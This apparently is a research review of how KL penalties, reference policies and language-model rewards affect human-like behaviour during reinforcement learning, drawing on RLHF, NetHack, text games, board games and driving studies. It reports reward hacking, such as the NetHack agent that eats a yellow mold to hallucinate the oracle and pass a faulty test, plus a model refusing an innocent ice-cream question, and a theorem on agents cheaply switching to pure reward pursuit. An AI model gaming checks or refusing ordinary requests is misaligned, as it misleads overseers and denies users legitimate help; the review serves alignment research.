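Training on the right-or-wrong reward lowered persona consistency by 0.13 and the score for speaking in character by 0.31. The mean still rose slightly because the other three measures improved, so the loss was fairly small and limited to particular aspects of style. Training to imitate worked solutions lowered persona consistency more. Mixing personas into the prompts raised it above its original level, even though the reward still checked only the answer. That fits the idea that style is mostly free behaviour on these problems. These runs didn't vary β, so they don't test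 the formula itself.

In the same paper, a language-model judge also chose which of two models sounded more like a kindergartener when told to be one. The judge preferred Llama 3.1 8B in 50.2% of comparisons and Qwen3-32B, whose training included right-or-wrong rewards, in 33.0%. The models also differ in developer, size and training data, so this is weak evidence that the reward caused the difference.

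### When the reference policy is an imitation of people

The reference policy is usually a model trained to predict what people do. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that staying close to such a predictor does not keep a capable agent close to the people it predicts.

Part of the problem is that the divergence is asymmetric. Training a predictor makes D(people‖predictor) small, so the predictor rarely gives a low probability to something people do, but it can still give some probability to things they never do. Suppose people never kick the kitten and the predictor gives kicking it a 1% chance. This error adds only 0.01 nats to D(people‖predictor). An agent that copies the predictor exactly then incurs no penalty, yet D(agent‖people) is infinite.

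The main argument adds several premises. In an unfamiliar situation, a careful predictor can't be sure what people would do, so it must leave some probability on many actions they would never take. A predictor that rightly favours simple explanations should be especially reluctant to rule out simple patterns of behaviour. Policies that earn nearly the maximum reward are often simple, because a short program can describe them, such as "search for whatever gets the most reward and do it". An agent trained on reward can find the policies on which the predictor left some probability and make them more likely. Finally, Cohen and colleagues assume that the reward is imperfect and that earning nearly all of it would be bad.

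Their theorem makes this precise for an ideal Bayesian predictor that considers every computable hypothesis about people's behaviour. For any hypothesis that fits the data so far, there is another program that follows it until some event that has never happened, then switches to pursuing reward. This second program fits the data equally well. It is a little longer, and each extra bit of length halves its initial weight. If the switch takes 30 extra bits to describe, the second program keeps at least one part in 2³⁰ of the original hypothesis's weight, and an agent can adopt the switch with a total penalty of about 21 nats.

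The agent incurs this penalty once but keeps receiving the reward. At β = 0.2, it would give up about four units of reward to be free to pursue reward from then on. The bound doesn't depend on how well the people behaved. More data helps only by making new events harder to describe, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extremely slowly.

Cohen and colleagues also tested the idea with Mixtral, an open language model trained to predict text. Mixtral served as the reference policy and also played a student in a written conversation, while the agent played the teacher. The agent earned more reward when the student's replies had a more positive tone, as rated by a small sentiment model. A fixed penalty per token (a word or part of one) worked badly because it either became negligible once the agent found a rewarding strategy or was so strong that the agent never learned anything. They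 therefore set a hard limit of either 10 or 20 nats on the total divergence per conversation.

With 20 nats of divergence, the agent learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns 0.5, so the agent collects a steady reward when both sides stay silent. Most of the divergence came in the first few exchanges, because after a couple of blank lines Mixtral predicts more blank lines, and continuing adds very little. With 10 nats, the agent did this only part of the time. Comparing transcripts, GPT-3.5 preferred the original model's teacher to the 20-nat agent 89% of the time and to the 10-nat agent 85% of the time. The effect was no weaker in longer conversations, although they spread the same total divergence over more tokens.

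This is fairly direct evidence about human-like style, because the normal teacher largely disappeared even though the reference model could produce one and the agent stayed within a strict limit on divergence. A divergence of 10 nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teaching conversations consists of a teacher repeatedly saying nothing.

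However, the experiment supports only part of the theory. The researchers acknowledge that silence is simple for reasons unrelated to its high reward, so the premise that the best policies are simple remains untested. They also considered both the predictor and the training too weak to validate the theorem directly. The theorem shows that a harmful policy with a small penalty exists, but not that ordinary training would find it. The reward was also crude. A language-model reward for good teaching would probably score silence badly, although a capable agent could then look for another simple pattern that satisfied both rewards.

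Cohen and colleagues show that total variation distance, a common alternative to KL divergence, is worse. Under it, the agent increases the probability only of actions that maximise reward, even when the reference policy is a perfect copy of people. KL divergence at least prevents the agent from taking actions that have zero probability under the reference policy. The paper does not conclude that designers should use a different measure of distance.

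Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the reference policy with a pessimistic imitator, which keeps a set of plausible hypotheses about people and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. If one plausible hypothesis assigns zero probability to kicking the kitten, so does the imitator. The probabilities then add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability the agent asks a person for help. These requests become rarer over time. If the set contains the true description of people's behaviour, which it does with high probability, any policy within a given divergence of the imitator is within the same divergence of the people it imitates. Nobody yet knows how to compute such an imitator at a practical scale, and they note that it would also limit how far an agent could surpass people.

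### What developers do with the penalty

Developers have mostly chosen β by trial and error. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, compared a range of coefficients. People rated the answers best at around 0.01 to 0.02, and poorly at 0 and at 2. *SuperHF* (2023) measured the average reward at the end of training, which was also highest at an intermediate coefficient: −2.86 without a penalty, −1.85 at 0.2 and −2.13 at 0.4. The best values differ tenfold, but they aren't comparable, because rescaling the reward changes the β needed for the same effect.

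In theory a penalty can only reduce the reward that the best policy earns. SuperHF's reward rose with the penalty coefficient because training with low coefficients was unstable. The paper also reports that when one of its models, trained by a related method with no penalty, was asked how an ice cream machine dispenses ice cream, it replied that the conversation could not continue because the content violated community standards. It gave some version of this reply to almost every hostile prompt and to some innocent ones.

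A stronger penalty doesn't preserve everything. On the smallest InstructGPT model, a coefficient of 2, 100 times the default, did not reverse a decline on public reading-comprehension tests, and it sharply reduced the reward. Mixing pretraining text into the updates did reverse the decline. A likely reason is that the penalty compares the two policies only on training prompts. It does little to preserve habits that appear on other prompts, including human-like ones.

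*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) adds that explicit penalties often make little difference compared with stopping training once the divergence reaches a chosen level. The two may be interchangeable for a short run, but early stopping can't protect style in a longer run because it works by ending training early.

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated) reports that reasoning training with right-or-wrong rewards stalls after a few hundred steps because the penalty for accumulated divergence comes to dominate the objective. ProRL, a 2025 method for prolonged training, avoids this by periodically replacing the reference policy with a recent copy of the model being trained. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) uses the same reset and reports that it lets the model keep improving. If the goal is to preserve the original style, however, the penalty is working as intended when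 it causes the stall.

Resets remove most of that protection. In the Bayesian reading, each reset makes the last conclusion the new prior and counts the same evidence again. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that if every round runs to its optimum, round i ends at the policy that a fixed reference would give with a coefficient of β/i. With β = 1 and a task advantage of 1, the un-human-like option from the first table reaches 2.7% after one round, 60% after five and 99.6% after ten. In theory, free behaviour would stay at 1%. In a real run, any accidental drift before a reset becomes part of the new reference, and nothing pulls the agent back to the original.

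If a language-model reward is also present, the resets amplify its effect too. Habits for which α1 × g exceeds α2 × Δ grow stronger with every round and the others fade, so after many resets the all-or-nothing threshold is the same as with no penalty.

Other developers have dropped the penalty. *DAPO* (2025), an open recipe for large-scale training, has no KL term in its objective. It limits the size of individual updates, which slows the agent's change without tying it to any starting point. *UloRL* (2025) followed *DAPO* in omitting the term. According to *Scaling Up RL*, the usual argument is that models naturally move far from their starting point when they learn long chains of reasoning, so holding them near it hinders learning.

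Papers from 2026 make different recommendations about the penalty. *Listwise Policy Optimization* (2026) sets β to zero, citing recent practice. The paper on gradient regularization found that resets worked better than a low β, and better than lowering β on a schedule with the same theoretical optimum in each round. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) keeps a penalty but measures it from the recent version of the agent that generated the training data, which amounts to resetting the reference almost continuously. Readers therefore need to check what the penalty is measured from when a training method is described as "KL-regularized". These recommendations are meant to improve reward, accuracy or training stability, so they provide little evidence about whether dropping the penalty makes a model's style less human-like.

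### The reference policy has to be human-like

A penalty preserves whatever the reference policy does, including its faults. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), which studies models that exploit mistakes in automatic marking, proves that a KL penalty limits how far a policy moves but not in which direction. The result guarantees that exploitation stays unlikely if it was unlikely under the reference policy and the permitted divergence is small.

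The second condition is hard to meet. If training is exact and starts at the reference policy, the penalised objective never falls, so β times the divergence can't exceed the reward gained. For rewards between 0 and 1, the divergence is therefore at most 1/β. At β = 0.01 the bound is 100 nats per answer, five times the limit under which the teacher in the experiment with Mixtral fell silent.

The first condition matters just as much for agents that learn a game from scratch. Their starting policy is close to random, and a penalty for leaving it would preserve that randomness. A designer needs a reference policy that already acts like a person, such as one trained to imitate human players or, for chatbots, a model trained to have a particular character. The designer could also train an agent with a language-model reward first, check its behaviour, and then freeze it as the reference for later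 training on the task.

The β needed to keep an un-human-like option below 50% depends on how often the reference policy chooses that option, so this rate is worth checking. If the rate is 1%, β must be at least 0.22 times the option's weighted task advantage, α2 × Δ. If it is 30%, β must be at least 1.18 times that advantage. If the reference policy already chooses the option more than half the time, no penalty is strong enough.

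## Experiments in games with language-model rewards

Game experiments show how adding two rewards together affects an agent that has no reference policy to constrain it. Much of the evidence comes from NetHack, where *Motif* was the founding experiment. Its agents learn the game from scratch, so any human-like habit they show must come from the language-model reward, the task or chance.

### Three agents in the same dungeon

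Klissarov and colleagues had Llama 2 70B compare game messages from ten training runs of an ordinary score-seeking agent. They sampled the runs every 100 million steps, so the messages cover both clumsy and fairly competent play. The researchers then trained agents on the game score alone, on the language-model reward alone, and on both.

| Training reward | Conduct | Games in which the agent kills its pet |
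|---|---|---|
| Game score only | Hurries down the dungeon while still weak | 99.4% ± 0.63% |
| Language-model reward only | Kills more monsters, gains more experience levels, lives longer | 33.4% ± 25.14% |
| Both | Goes down with better fighting skills, collects more gold and points, lives less long than with the language-model reward only | No rate reported |

The agent with both rewards scored highest. The agent trained on the language-model reward alone came second, ahead of the agent trained on the score itself.

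The score-only agent hurries because reaching a new level and collecting the gold there earn points immediately, but it then meets monsters it is too weak to fight. The careful agent has more points by the end of the game. Much of its caution therefore seems to help its score (a negative task advantage, Δ), which the score-only agent failed to discover during training. A heavier task reward or a better optimizer would not obviously remove this kind of caution, and a good enough optimizer might produce it without a language model.

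Adding the task reward does seem to make the agent less cautious. The agent with both rewards went deeper and scored more, but it died sooner, even though it kept its fighting skills. This is the closest result in *Motif* to a direct observation of dilution. It is ambiguous, though, because a person playing for points would also take more risks once strong enough to survive them.

### The pet

Sparing the pet is a clearer test because the behaviour is plainly contested. The drop from 99.4% to 33.4% is large, but the second figure is very uncertain. If its ± value is a standard deviation across training runs, as it is for the main performance results in *Motif*, then some runs probably produced agents that almost always spared the pet, while others produced agents that killed it in more than half of their games.

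Klissarov and colleagues write that agents trained with Motif are less likely to kill their pet, but they give a rate only for agents with no task reward. They don't report the rate for agents trained on both rewards, which would be the most direct evidence on dilution. That rate could be 35% or 95% and still be consistent with everything else in the paper.

The reason the rate fell is also unclear. Messages about kicking the kitten earn no reward, but neither does "You swap places with your kitten", which appears when the player walks past a pet. Keeping the pet alive may still help the agent reach other events that earn reward. A simpler explanation is that an agent not rewarded for points gains nothing by killing its pet, and the remaining third of cases are accidents and careless attacks.

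If the simpler explanation is right, the reward contains no preference for sparing the pet, and the agent spares it only because it has no incentive to kill it. The g in the weight threshold is then about zero, so any positive α2 would eventually lead the agent to kill its pet again. An agent that earns the same reward for every message could help to settle this. If it also killed its pet about a third of the time, the language model's preferences would have nothing to do with the result. Klissarov and colleagues trained such an agent as a baseline but reported only how well it performed.

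### Turning up the task weight

Klissarov and colleagues also varied α2 on the score task. The agents scored best when α2 was around 0.1, the same as α1. As α2 rose further, the score tended to fall, eventually to the level of the score-only agent.

The language model's influence may have faded until the agent sought only score, but the experiment does not establish this, because it measured score and not style, and two agents can earn the same score in quite different ways.

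There is also a reason to doubt that the curve describes the best policies at all (this argument is original and does not come from the paper). Suppose training always found the best policy for the weights it was given. Let T be a policy's expected task return and L its expected language-model return, already multiplied by α1. Take two task weights a < b, and mark the returns of the best policy for each weight with the matching subscript. Since each policy is best under its own weight,

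a·T_a + L_a ≥ a·T_b + L_b,

b·T_b + L_b ≥ b·T_a + L_a.

Adding the two lines and cancelling gives (b − a)(T_b − T_a) ≥ 0. The task return at the optimum can therefore never fall when the task weight rises. In the experiment the score did fall, so the agents with heavy task weights had probably stopped well short of their best policies. (Training maximises a discounted return and the experiment reports the plain score, which could explain a small fall but probably not one this large.)

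On this reading, the language-model reward mainly helped agents learn skills that they did not learn from the score alone, and a heavy task weight overwhelmed this effect. The agents trained with the heaviest task weight may never have learned to play like a careful person, rather than learning to and then losing the style. Only a record of their behaviour early in training could show whether they played that way at first.

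In the other NetHack tasks, the nominal weights favour the task reward much more. The agent receives 50 for reaching a goal and α2 is 10, so one success is worth 500. With α1 at 0.1, a message one standard deviation above the average earns 0.1 the first time it appears in a game. A success is thus worth as much as 5,000 such messages, before discounting. In the easiest of these tasks, reaching the second level, agents with both rewards learned faster than agents with a standard bonus for novelty, but ended with a lower success rate. Klissarov and colleagues don't explain the gap, but the language-model reward may still have led agents to stop to open doors and fight.

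### What the reward leaves out

Two details of *Motif*'s reward probably make human-like habits easier to dilute, though this is an inference from the design that the experiments did not test.

Klissarov and colleagues divide the reward for a message by the cube of the number of times it has appeared in the game, so the tenth appearance is worth a thousandth of the first. Without a correction of this sort, the agent got stuck in endless loops, trying to interact with armour and weapons that its set of actions did not let it use.

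The division also means that most of the language model's influence comes early in each game. An agent trained on both rewards might play like a careful person on the first levels and play for score later, and an average over whole games would hide the change. Careful play also lengthens games, which extends the part in which the task reward dominates.

Second, the cut-off at the median turns the penalty for kicking the kitten into a zero, so only the task reward counts in that decision. Klissarov and colleagues acknowledge that the cut-off discards some of the meaning in the rankings.

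Keeping the negative scores would give the pet some protection, although the count would weaken that too. An agent would receive the full penalty for its first kick and a thousandth of it for the tenth. The penalties might not reduce performance much, since Klissarov and colleagues found that the agent's score was generally robust to the choice of cut-off, but they did not report how different cut-offs affected the pet.

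### Hallucinating the goal

The hardest task is to find the oracle, a character who lives below the fifth level of the dungeon. Agents trained on either reward alone made no real progress. Agents trained on both succeeded in about 30% of games, which no earlier method had managed without human demonstrations.

However, Klissarov and colleagues watched these agents play and found that they almost never left the first level. The test for success only checks whether a character next to the agent looks like the oracle. The agent survived for thousands of turns until it met a yellow mold, killed it and ate the corpse, which causes hallucinations. A hallucinating player sees monsters as random creatures from elsewhere in the game. The agent then stayed near a monster without fighting back, and if the agent lived long enough, the monster came to look like the oracle.

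Klissarov and colleagues call this misalignment by composition, in which two rewards that each produce acceptable behaviour alone produce misaligned behaviour when added together. The trick earned task reward, and the agent learned from the language-model reward to survive long enough to perform it. The agent trained on the task reward alone never discovered the trick.

The agent exploited a faulty test, which is not dilution. Its patience and skill at staying alive made the trick possible, and the trick did not involve finding the oracle. The agent stopped exploring only because the faulty test made exploring unnecessary. Klissarov and colleagues also built a "sober" version of the task, in which success counts only if the agent is not hallucinating. Agents with both rewards still solved it, though less often. This version would be the right place to look for dilution, because the exploit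 no longer works, but the paper reports only success rates.

The episode suggests that a language-model reward could undermine itself by making the agent more capable. A more capable agent can earn more of the task reward, including rewards for behaviour that people would dislike. This affects the weight threshold in the same way as a stronger optimizer, because Δ grows as the agent finds better uses for its skills.

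The exploit also depended on the wording of the prompt. Klissarov and colleagues tried a second prompt with nearly the same request, but asked the language model to comment on its uncertainty and called the texts "messages" instead of "descriptions". With the resulting reward, the agents went down the dungeon to look for the real oracle. The rewording did not significantly change performance on the score task. A habit that survives under one prompt might therefore disappear under another that seems equivalent, at least on tasks with a narrow definition of success.

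### Weights for dense and sparse tasks

Zheng and colleagues trained every agent for two billion steps, with five runs per method. Agents trained with their system, ONI, roughly matched *Motif*'s on most tasks.

They also searched for the best weight on the language-model reward, α1. In two of their three variants, it was 0.1 on the score task, where points arrive constantly, and 0.4 or 0.5 on the sparse tasks, which reward only success. The third variant was less sensitive to α1 and used 0.05 throughout. Like Klissarov and colleagues, they set the weight on the task reward, α2, to 0.1 on the score task and 10 on the others. In the first two variants, the ratio of α1 to α2 was therefore 1 on the score task and only about 0.04 or 0.05 on the sparse tasks, so the language-model reward had less relative weight there despite the larger α1.

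Neither ratio is a good measure of how much each reward influences the agent during training. On a sparse task, the agent gets no task reward until its first success, so until then it is in effect training on the language-model reward alone, whatever the value of α2. Once it starts to succeed, the task reward suddenly matters a great deal. An agent tested before its first success would show no dilution even if α2 were very large.

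Zheng and colleagues chose their weights for performance and did not measure how often agents killed their pets. Their two simpler variants treat harm as *Motif* does. In the prompt, they tell the language model to give one label to extremely helpful messages and another to everything "unhelpful, neutral, and lukewarm", so kicking a kitten would presumably get the same label as walking into a wall.

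A good score does not show that a language model's judgement shaped how an agent plays. The ONI experiments included an agent whose reward came from simple word matching between each game message and a written goal, with no language model judging events. It performed nearly as well as the others on the main tasks. The experiments then tested two opposite goals, to collect gold without killing monsters and to kill monsters without collecting gold. Word matching produced two agents that behaved almost identically, whereas ONI produced one that concentrated on gold and another that concentrated on fighting.

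*MaestroMotif* (Klissarov, Henaff and colleagues, 2024), a successor to *Motif*, trains five skills, such as exploring a level or trading with shopkeepers, purely on rewards from a language model, so no task reward can dilute them. A second language model then writes a short program that chooses when to use each skill, and the agent carries out new tasks without further training. The agents still succeeded on difficult tasks where agents trained specifically for those tasks struggled. This approach may be a practical way to keep a style, but it doesn't show what a task reward would have done to that style.

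### Moral judgements against points

Older evidence comes from text adventure games. Hendrycks and colleagues annotated 25 of them in 2021, which allows a direct comparison between misconduct and points. In the table, a "fine" subtracts 0.5 from the reward for each flagged action, and a "near-ban" subtracts 10 from a flagged action's estimated value when the agent chooses what to do.

| Agent | Misdeeds per episode, weighted by severity | Share of available points | Misdeeds per 1% of points |
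|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, chooses among suggested actions | 2.75 | 0.88% | 3.12 |
| Trained on points only | 3.13 | 3.68% | 0.85 |
| Fine, flags from a language model | 2.15 | 3.68% | 0.58 |
| Near-ban, flags from a language model | 1.90 | 3.64% | 0.52 |
| Fine, perfect flags | 1.26 | 3.64% | 0.35 |
| Near-ban, perfect flags | 0.13 | 3.52% | 0.04 |
| Human expert | 14.12 | 100% | 0.14 |

The near-ban with flags from a language model reduced misdeeds by 39% compared with training on points alone. The paper's text reports a reduction of 64%, which does not match its own figures. Points fell only slightly. Even the near-ban with perfect flags, which removed almost all misdeeds, lowered the share of points only from 3.68% to 3.52%.

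At this level of skill, then, the agents could behave well and lose very few points. Training on points quadrupled their points but raised their misdeeds by only 14% over the untrained agent, so most of the bad behaviour was there before training began. The human expert's score for misdeeds suggests that better players would have to give up more points to behave well. An agent that could earn half of the points would probably have to choose between points and decency much more often than these agents did.

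The choice of judge also affected which kinds of misconduct became less common. Hendrycks and colleagues replaced the model that flagged immoral actions with one that estimated how pleasant a situation was. Overall misconduct was higher, at 2.44, but the most serious misdeeds, such as murder, fell from 0.054 to 0.040 per episode. A single measure of human-like style could miss such a shift.

The same paper comes closest to recording style over training. It plots misdeeds against training steps for the points-only agent and for the agent with the near-ban, and the second agent behaved better at every stage. But the runs were less than a hundred-thousandth as long as *Motif*'s. The near-ban also acts directly on each choice, so the agent did not have to retain good behaviour as a learned habit. It would choose a forbidden action only if it came to value that action at around 10 points more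 than the alternatives, which was probably rare for agents that earned so few points.

Later work on these games has mostly continued to change how the agent chooses actions rather than what it is rewarded for. *Aligning to Social Norms and Values in Interactive Narratives* (Ammanabrolu, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) uses a language model with social knowledge to remove harmful options before the agent chooses. It reports 4% better task performance than the previous best and 25% less harmful behaviour than strong competing methods. *Stay Moral and Explore* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2023) trains a moral policy beside the task policy and combines the two when the agent acts. *Human-Guided Moral Decision Making in Text-Based Games*, also by Shi, Fang and colleagues, describes a related method that learns personal values from a small amount of human feedback. An agent that filters its options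 or consults a second policy keeps that protection however long task training lasts, so these results are better evidence of how well the filters work than of whether a rewarded habit would persist.

The MACHIAVELLI benchmark of 2023 applied the same approach to a larger collection of choose-your-own-adventure games, and it tracks deception and power-seeking as well as harm. The paper reported some tension between earning points and behaving ethically, and found that steering agents with language models could reduce it. The benchmark compares finished agents, so it doesn't measure how the trade-off changes during training.

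### The missing experiment

None of these projects followed a human-like habit through a long training run with two rewards, though a study elsewhere may have. The experiment would be fairly easy to run with the code that Klissarov and colleagues released for *Motif*. The code has a separate weight setting for each reward, trains for two billion steps, and saves a copy of the agent every 10 million steps. By default it keeps only five copies, so a finished run has no record of how the agent played for most of its training. The results released with the code show average returns over time but include no data on pets or lifespans.

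A basic version would hold α1 at 0.1 and train agents with α2 at 0, 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10, keeping every saved copy. Each copy would play several hundred games, and the researcher would record how often the agent kills its pet, when in the game each killing happens, how long the agent lives, and how deep it goes at each experience level. The timing of the killings matters because the language-model reward fades as messages repeat. At the 20,000 steps per second that Klissarov and colleagues report for a single graphics processor, one run takes about 28 hours. Ten runs at each of the five weights would take about 1,400 processor-hours, which a university laboratory could manage.

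Ten runs may be too few to detect small changes. If the pet-killing rate has a standard deviation of 25 percentage points between runs, as it may have done in *Motif*, the standard error is about 8 points for the average of ten runs and about 11 for the difference between two such averages. Ten runs would then be enough to tell 33% from 99%, but not to detect a rise from 33% to 45%. Following the same runs over time would help, because researchers could compare each agent with its earlier self.

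The runs with α2 at zero would show whether the habit drifts even without a task reward. Agents that earn the same reward for every message would show how often an agent kills its pet when the language model's preferences don't affect the reward. Runs with the negative scores restored would test whether the cut-off at the median matters. A second prompt would show how far the results depend on the wording.

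If the threshold theory is right, behaviour involving the pet should be among the first to disappear as α2 rises, while caution that helps with the task should survive or even increase. Some runs should continue to perhaps ten billion steps, to separate the effect of a heavier task weight from that of longer training. If the rate is still climbing at that point, the figures at two billion steps understate the loss. A level rate would be less conclusive, for the reasons described with the small model of slow unlearning, and should be checked by starting other agents with the opposite habit.

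The same set-up could test a KL penalty, with an agent trained only on the language-model reward as the reference policy. The penalty coefficient β would depend heavily on which agent is used. If killing the pet is treated as a single choice per game, keeping the rate below one half requires a β of at least 1.45 times the weighted task advantage when the reference kills its pet in 33.4% of games, but only 0.34 times when it does so in 5%. Since the runs in *Motif* seem to have varied so much, a researcher could probably find an agent that kills its pet less often by checking each one before freezing it.

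## Experiments with agents anchored to human play

The NetHack experiments varied the weight of the task reward but did not record how style changed. Researchers working on board games and driving have come closer to measuring this. They train a network to imitate people, freeze it, and then penalise an agent for departing from it, using a KL penalty or something similar. Lowering the penalty's coefficient has the same effect as raising the task weight, so an experiment that lowers it step by step shows how a heavier task reward affects human-like style.

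These results carry over only in part to language-model rewards. A model trained to imitate people learns how often they do each thing, including things that no judge would reward, so it can preserve much more detail than a score for each event. Imitation also requires records of people doing the task, which exist for chess but not for most tasks. Anchored agents should also lose each habit gradually rather than all at once.

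### Chess and Go

In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) began with networks that imitate human players. The chess networks, called Maia, were trained on roughly 10 million online games at each of three skill levels, and the Go network was trained on about 73,000 professional games. Networks like these predict people's moves well, but at higher skill levels they play worse than the people they imitate.

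Jacob and colleagues added lookahead through Monte Carlo tree search, a standard method in game programs. The search tries out continuations, estimates how good each move is, and explores the promising moves more. A constant, c, sets how strongly the search favours moves to which the imitation network gives high probability, which works as an approximate KL penalty for departing from that network. The search reproduces the network's choices when c is very large and ignores them when c is near zero. Each search ran only 50 trial continuations.

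| c | Chess: human moves predicted | Chess: win rate against the imitation network | Go: human moves predicted | Go: win rate against the imitation network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 53.2% | – | 57.8% | – |
| 10 | 53.6% | 72.2% | 58.1% | 73.2% |
| 5 | 54.0% | 79.5% | 58.3% | 80.5% |
| 2 | 54.3% | 88.0% | 58.5% | 87.6% |
| 1 | 53.8% | 92.2% | 58.1% | 94.6% |
| 0.5 | 52.4% | 94.4% | 57.1% | 96.4% |

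Lowering c to 2 made the agents much stronger and slightly more human-like. Good players look ahead, so an agent that looks ahead a little resembles them more than one that doesn't. Below c = 2, the agents kept getting stronger but became less human-like. The chess agent showed mild dilution between c = 2 and c = 0.5, as its win rate rose by about 6 points but its accuracy fell by about 2 points, to below that of the network that does no search.

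The turning point depends on the skill of the players the agent should resemble. The chess figures in the table are for players rated 1900 to 1999. For beginners rated around 1100, the best setting, c = 5, improved accuracy by only 0.2 points, and c = 0.5 lowered it by 3.7 points. For the higher-rated players, search helped more in slow games (2.2 points) than in fast ones (0.8), presumably because people with more time plan more.

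A stronger optimizer can loosen this anchor even if c stays the same. According to a formula in the paper's appendix, the strength of the implied penalty is about c divided by the square root of the number of continuations searched, which is roughly 0.29 here at c = 2. A search 100 times as long would have a penalty one tenth as strong, equivalent to using c = 0.2 in the short search. This is an extrapolation from the formula, because Jacob and colleagues kept the search short.

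### Go without a human anchor

AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, shows how much an agent's play can differ from human play when nothing anchors it to human games. In *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*, Silver and colleagues (2017) trained one network entirely on games against itself (self-play) and another with the same architecture to imitate human games. The imitation network remained better at predicting professional moves, but the self-play network was beating it within 24 hours of training.

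During training, the self-play agent discovered several of the standard corner sequences that professionals use, but it later came to prefer variations that people had not known. The human sequences appeared because they were good, and the agent switched when it found better ones. This fits the earlier three-option example, in which a human-like option becomes more common over a long stretch of training and then less common.

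Jacob and colleagues tested three networks from KataGo, an open Go program that also learns from self-play, with strengths ranging from upper amateur to superhuman. The networks matched about 35%, 43% and 43% of professional moves, compared with 57.8% for the imitation network. An agent can therefore match about 43% of professional moves without being anchored to human play. The remaining gap of about 15 points is roughly the part of professional play that self-play doesn't produce. Accuracy did not fall from the smallest network to the largest, so greater strength doesn't always mean less human-like play.

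However, predicting moves is a crude test of style because every move counts equally. An agent that made one bizarre move per game would barely lower its score.

### Diplomacy

In Diplomacy, seven players compete for control of Europe and reveal their orders at the same time. Winning usually takes help from other players. The "no-press" version forbids communication, so players have to infer each other's intentions from their moves.

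For this game, Jacob and colleagues developed piKL, a search method that penalizes each player for departing from an imitation of human play. The penalty's coefficient, λ, corresponds to β. The second column of the table is this report's own calculation and assumes that the search measures value on the same scale as the final score. The third column gives the agent's average score against six copies of the imitation network. An equally skilled agent would average 14.3%.

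| λ | Increase in the odds of an order worth one more percentage point | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times | 21.1% |
| 0.01 | 2.7 times | 44.2% |
| 0.001 | 22,000 times | 52.7% |
| 0.0001 | No practical limit | 49.7% |
| No penalty | No limit | 46.5% |

At λ = 0.1, the agent predicted human orders about as well as the imitation network and was clearly stronger. At λ = 0.001, it predicted them about 6 percentage points better than search without a penalty and also scored higher.

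The result at 0.001 is surprising because a gain of one percentage point outweighs almost any human habit at that setting, so the penalty can do little more than decide between orders of nearly equal value. The penalty still mattered, which suggests that many choices in Diplomacy are between such orders.

Even the unpenalised agents chose among fairly human options, because the search considered at most 30 orders per player, drawn from those that the imitation network rated most likely. DORA, an agent that learned Diplomacy from scratch, matched only 29.1% of human orders. A related agent that started from a human-trained policy matched 37.8%, so a human starting point without a penalty seems to preserve at best some of the human style.

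The penalty probably raises the score because the agent has to predict what the other players will do, and piKL also anchors its model of them to human play. This helps when they do play like people. Against a more varied group of opponents, piKL scored 32.9% and a search method without a penalty scored 31.3%, a difference that could be chance.

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, replaced the single coefficient with a range. The values of λ run from small, for a player who calculates closely, to large, for one who mostly follows habit. Their agent acts with a small λ but assumes that the other players' values vary. They used this anchoring method during self-play training as well as in play.

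Two versions played in a 200-game tournament with 62 human participants, from beginners to experts. Both scored higher on average than any participant who played more than two games, and a rating model ranked them first and third. The tournament shows that an anchor can stay in place through long training without making an agent weak against people, but it did not measure playing style.

### Driving

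The driving experiments are more relevant to the question of training length. Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, trained agents on 200 recorded traffic scenes. An agent earned a reward of 1 for reaching its destination within eight seconds and nothing otherwise. The simulator removed cars that crashed or left the road. The reward had no term for driving smoothly or keeping a safe distance.

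Cornelisse and Vinitsky trained one set of driving agents by self-play alone and another by self-play with a small KL penalty for deviating from an imitation policy, which was trained on 30 minutes of human driving. They tested each agent first with copies of itself driving every other car, and then among recorded human drivers.

| Measure | Imitation only | Self-play | Self-play with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
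| Reached destination, among copies | 50.2% | 93.4% | 93.4% |
| Collided, among copies | 14.0% | 4.0% | 3.0% |
| Reached destination, among recorded drivers | 51.7% | 72.8% | 83.8% |
| Collided, among recorded drivers | 12.0% | 24.2% | 10.1% |
| Average distance from the human path | 0.31 | 1.32 | 0.54 |
| Average error in acceleration | 1.71 | 3.93 | 2.09 |

The penalty cut the agents' distance from the human path by about 60%, with almost no change in their success when driving among copies of themselves. When the agents drove among recorded human drivers, it reduced collisions by more than half. Agents with the penalty kept farther from other cars and drove in ways that fitted what the recorded drivers were about to do. The recorded drivers could not react to the agents, so some of the collisions might not happen on a real road.

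Unlike these figures, a repeat with ten runs of each kind on 50 scenes showed the penalty slightly worsening performance. Agents with the penalty reached their destination 91.1% of the time, against 93.6% without it, and collided more often (5.0% against 3.3%). Both differences are nearly three times their standard errors, so the lower collision rate among copies in the main results may have been luck. Luck is a less likely explanation for the large benefit among human drivers, though Cornelisse and Vinitsky didn't repeat that comparison over ten runs.

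In the run without a penalty, the agent's divergence from the imitation policy kept growing even after the reward curve had levelled off, so a flat reward curve doesn't show that an agent's style has stopped changing. With the penalty, the divergence stayed small throughout training.

There are two reasons for caution. First, the unpenalised agent started from random weights, so it never had a human style to lose. Second, the divergence can rise even when the driving looks the same. Cornelisse and Vinitsky measured it from the human policy to the agent, the reverse of the direction in the earlier theory. Measured this way, it grows as the agent becomes more certain of its own choices and gives the human action less probability, even if the agent would hardly ever have chosen that action.

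With the direction reversed, the penalty grows without limit as the agent's rate of giving way approaches zero, if people sometimes give way. This discourages the agent from dropping even rare courtesies. But the penalty for behaviour people never show is small, at only about 0.7 nats for an agent that spends half its time on it. Jacob and colleagues used one direction in chess and Go and the other in Diplomacy, and did not find the choice critical.

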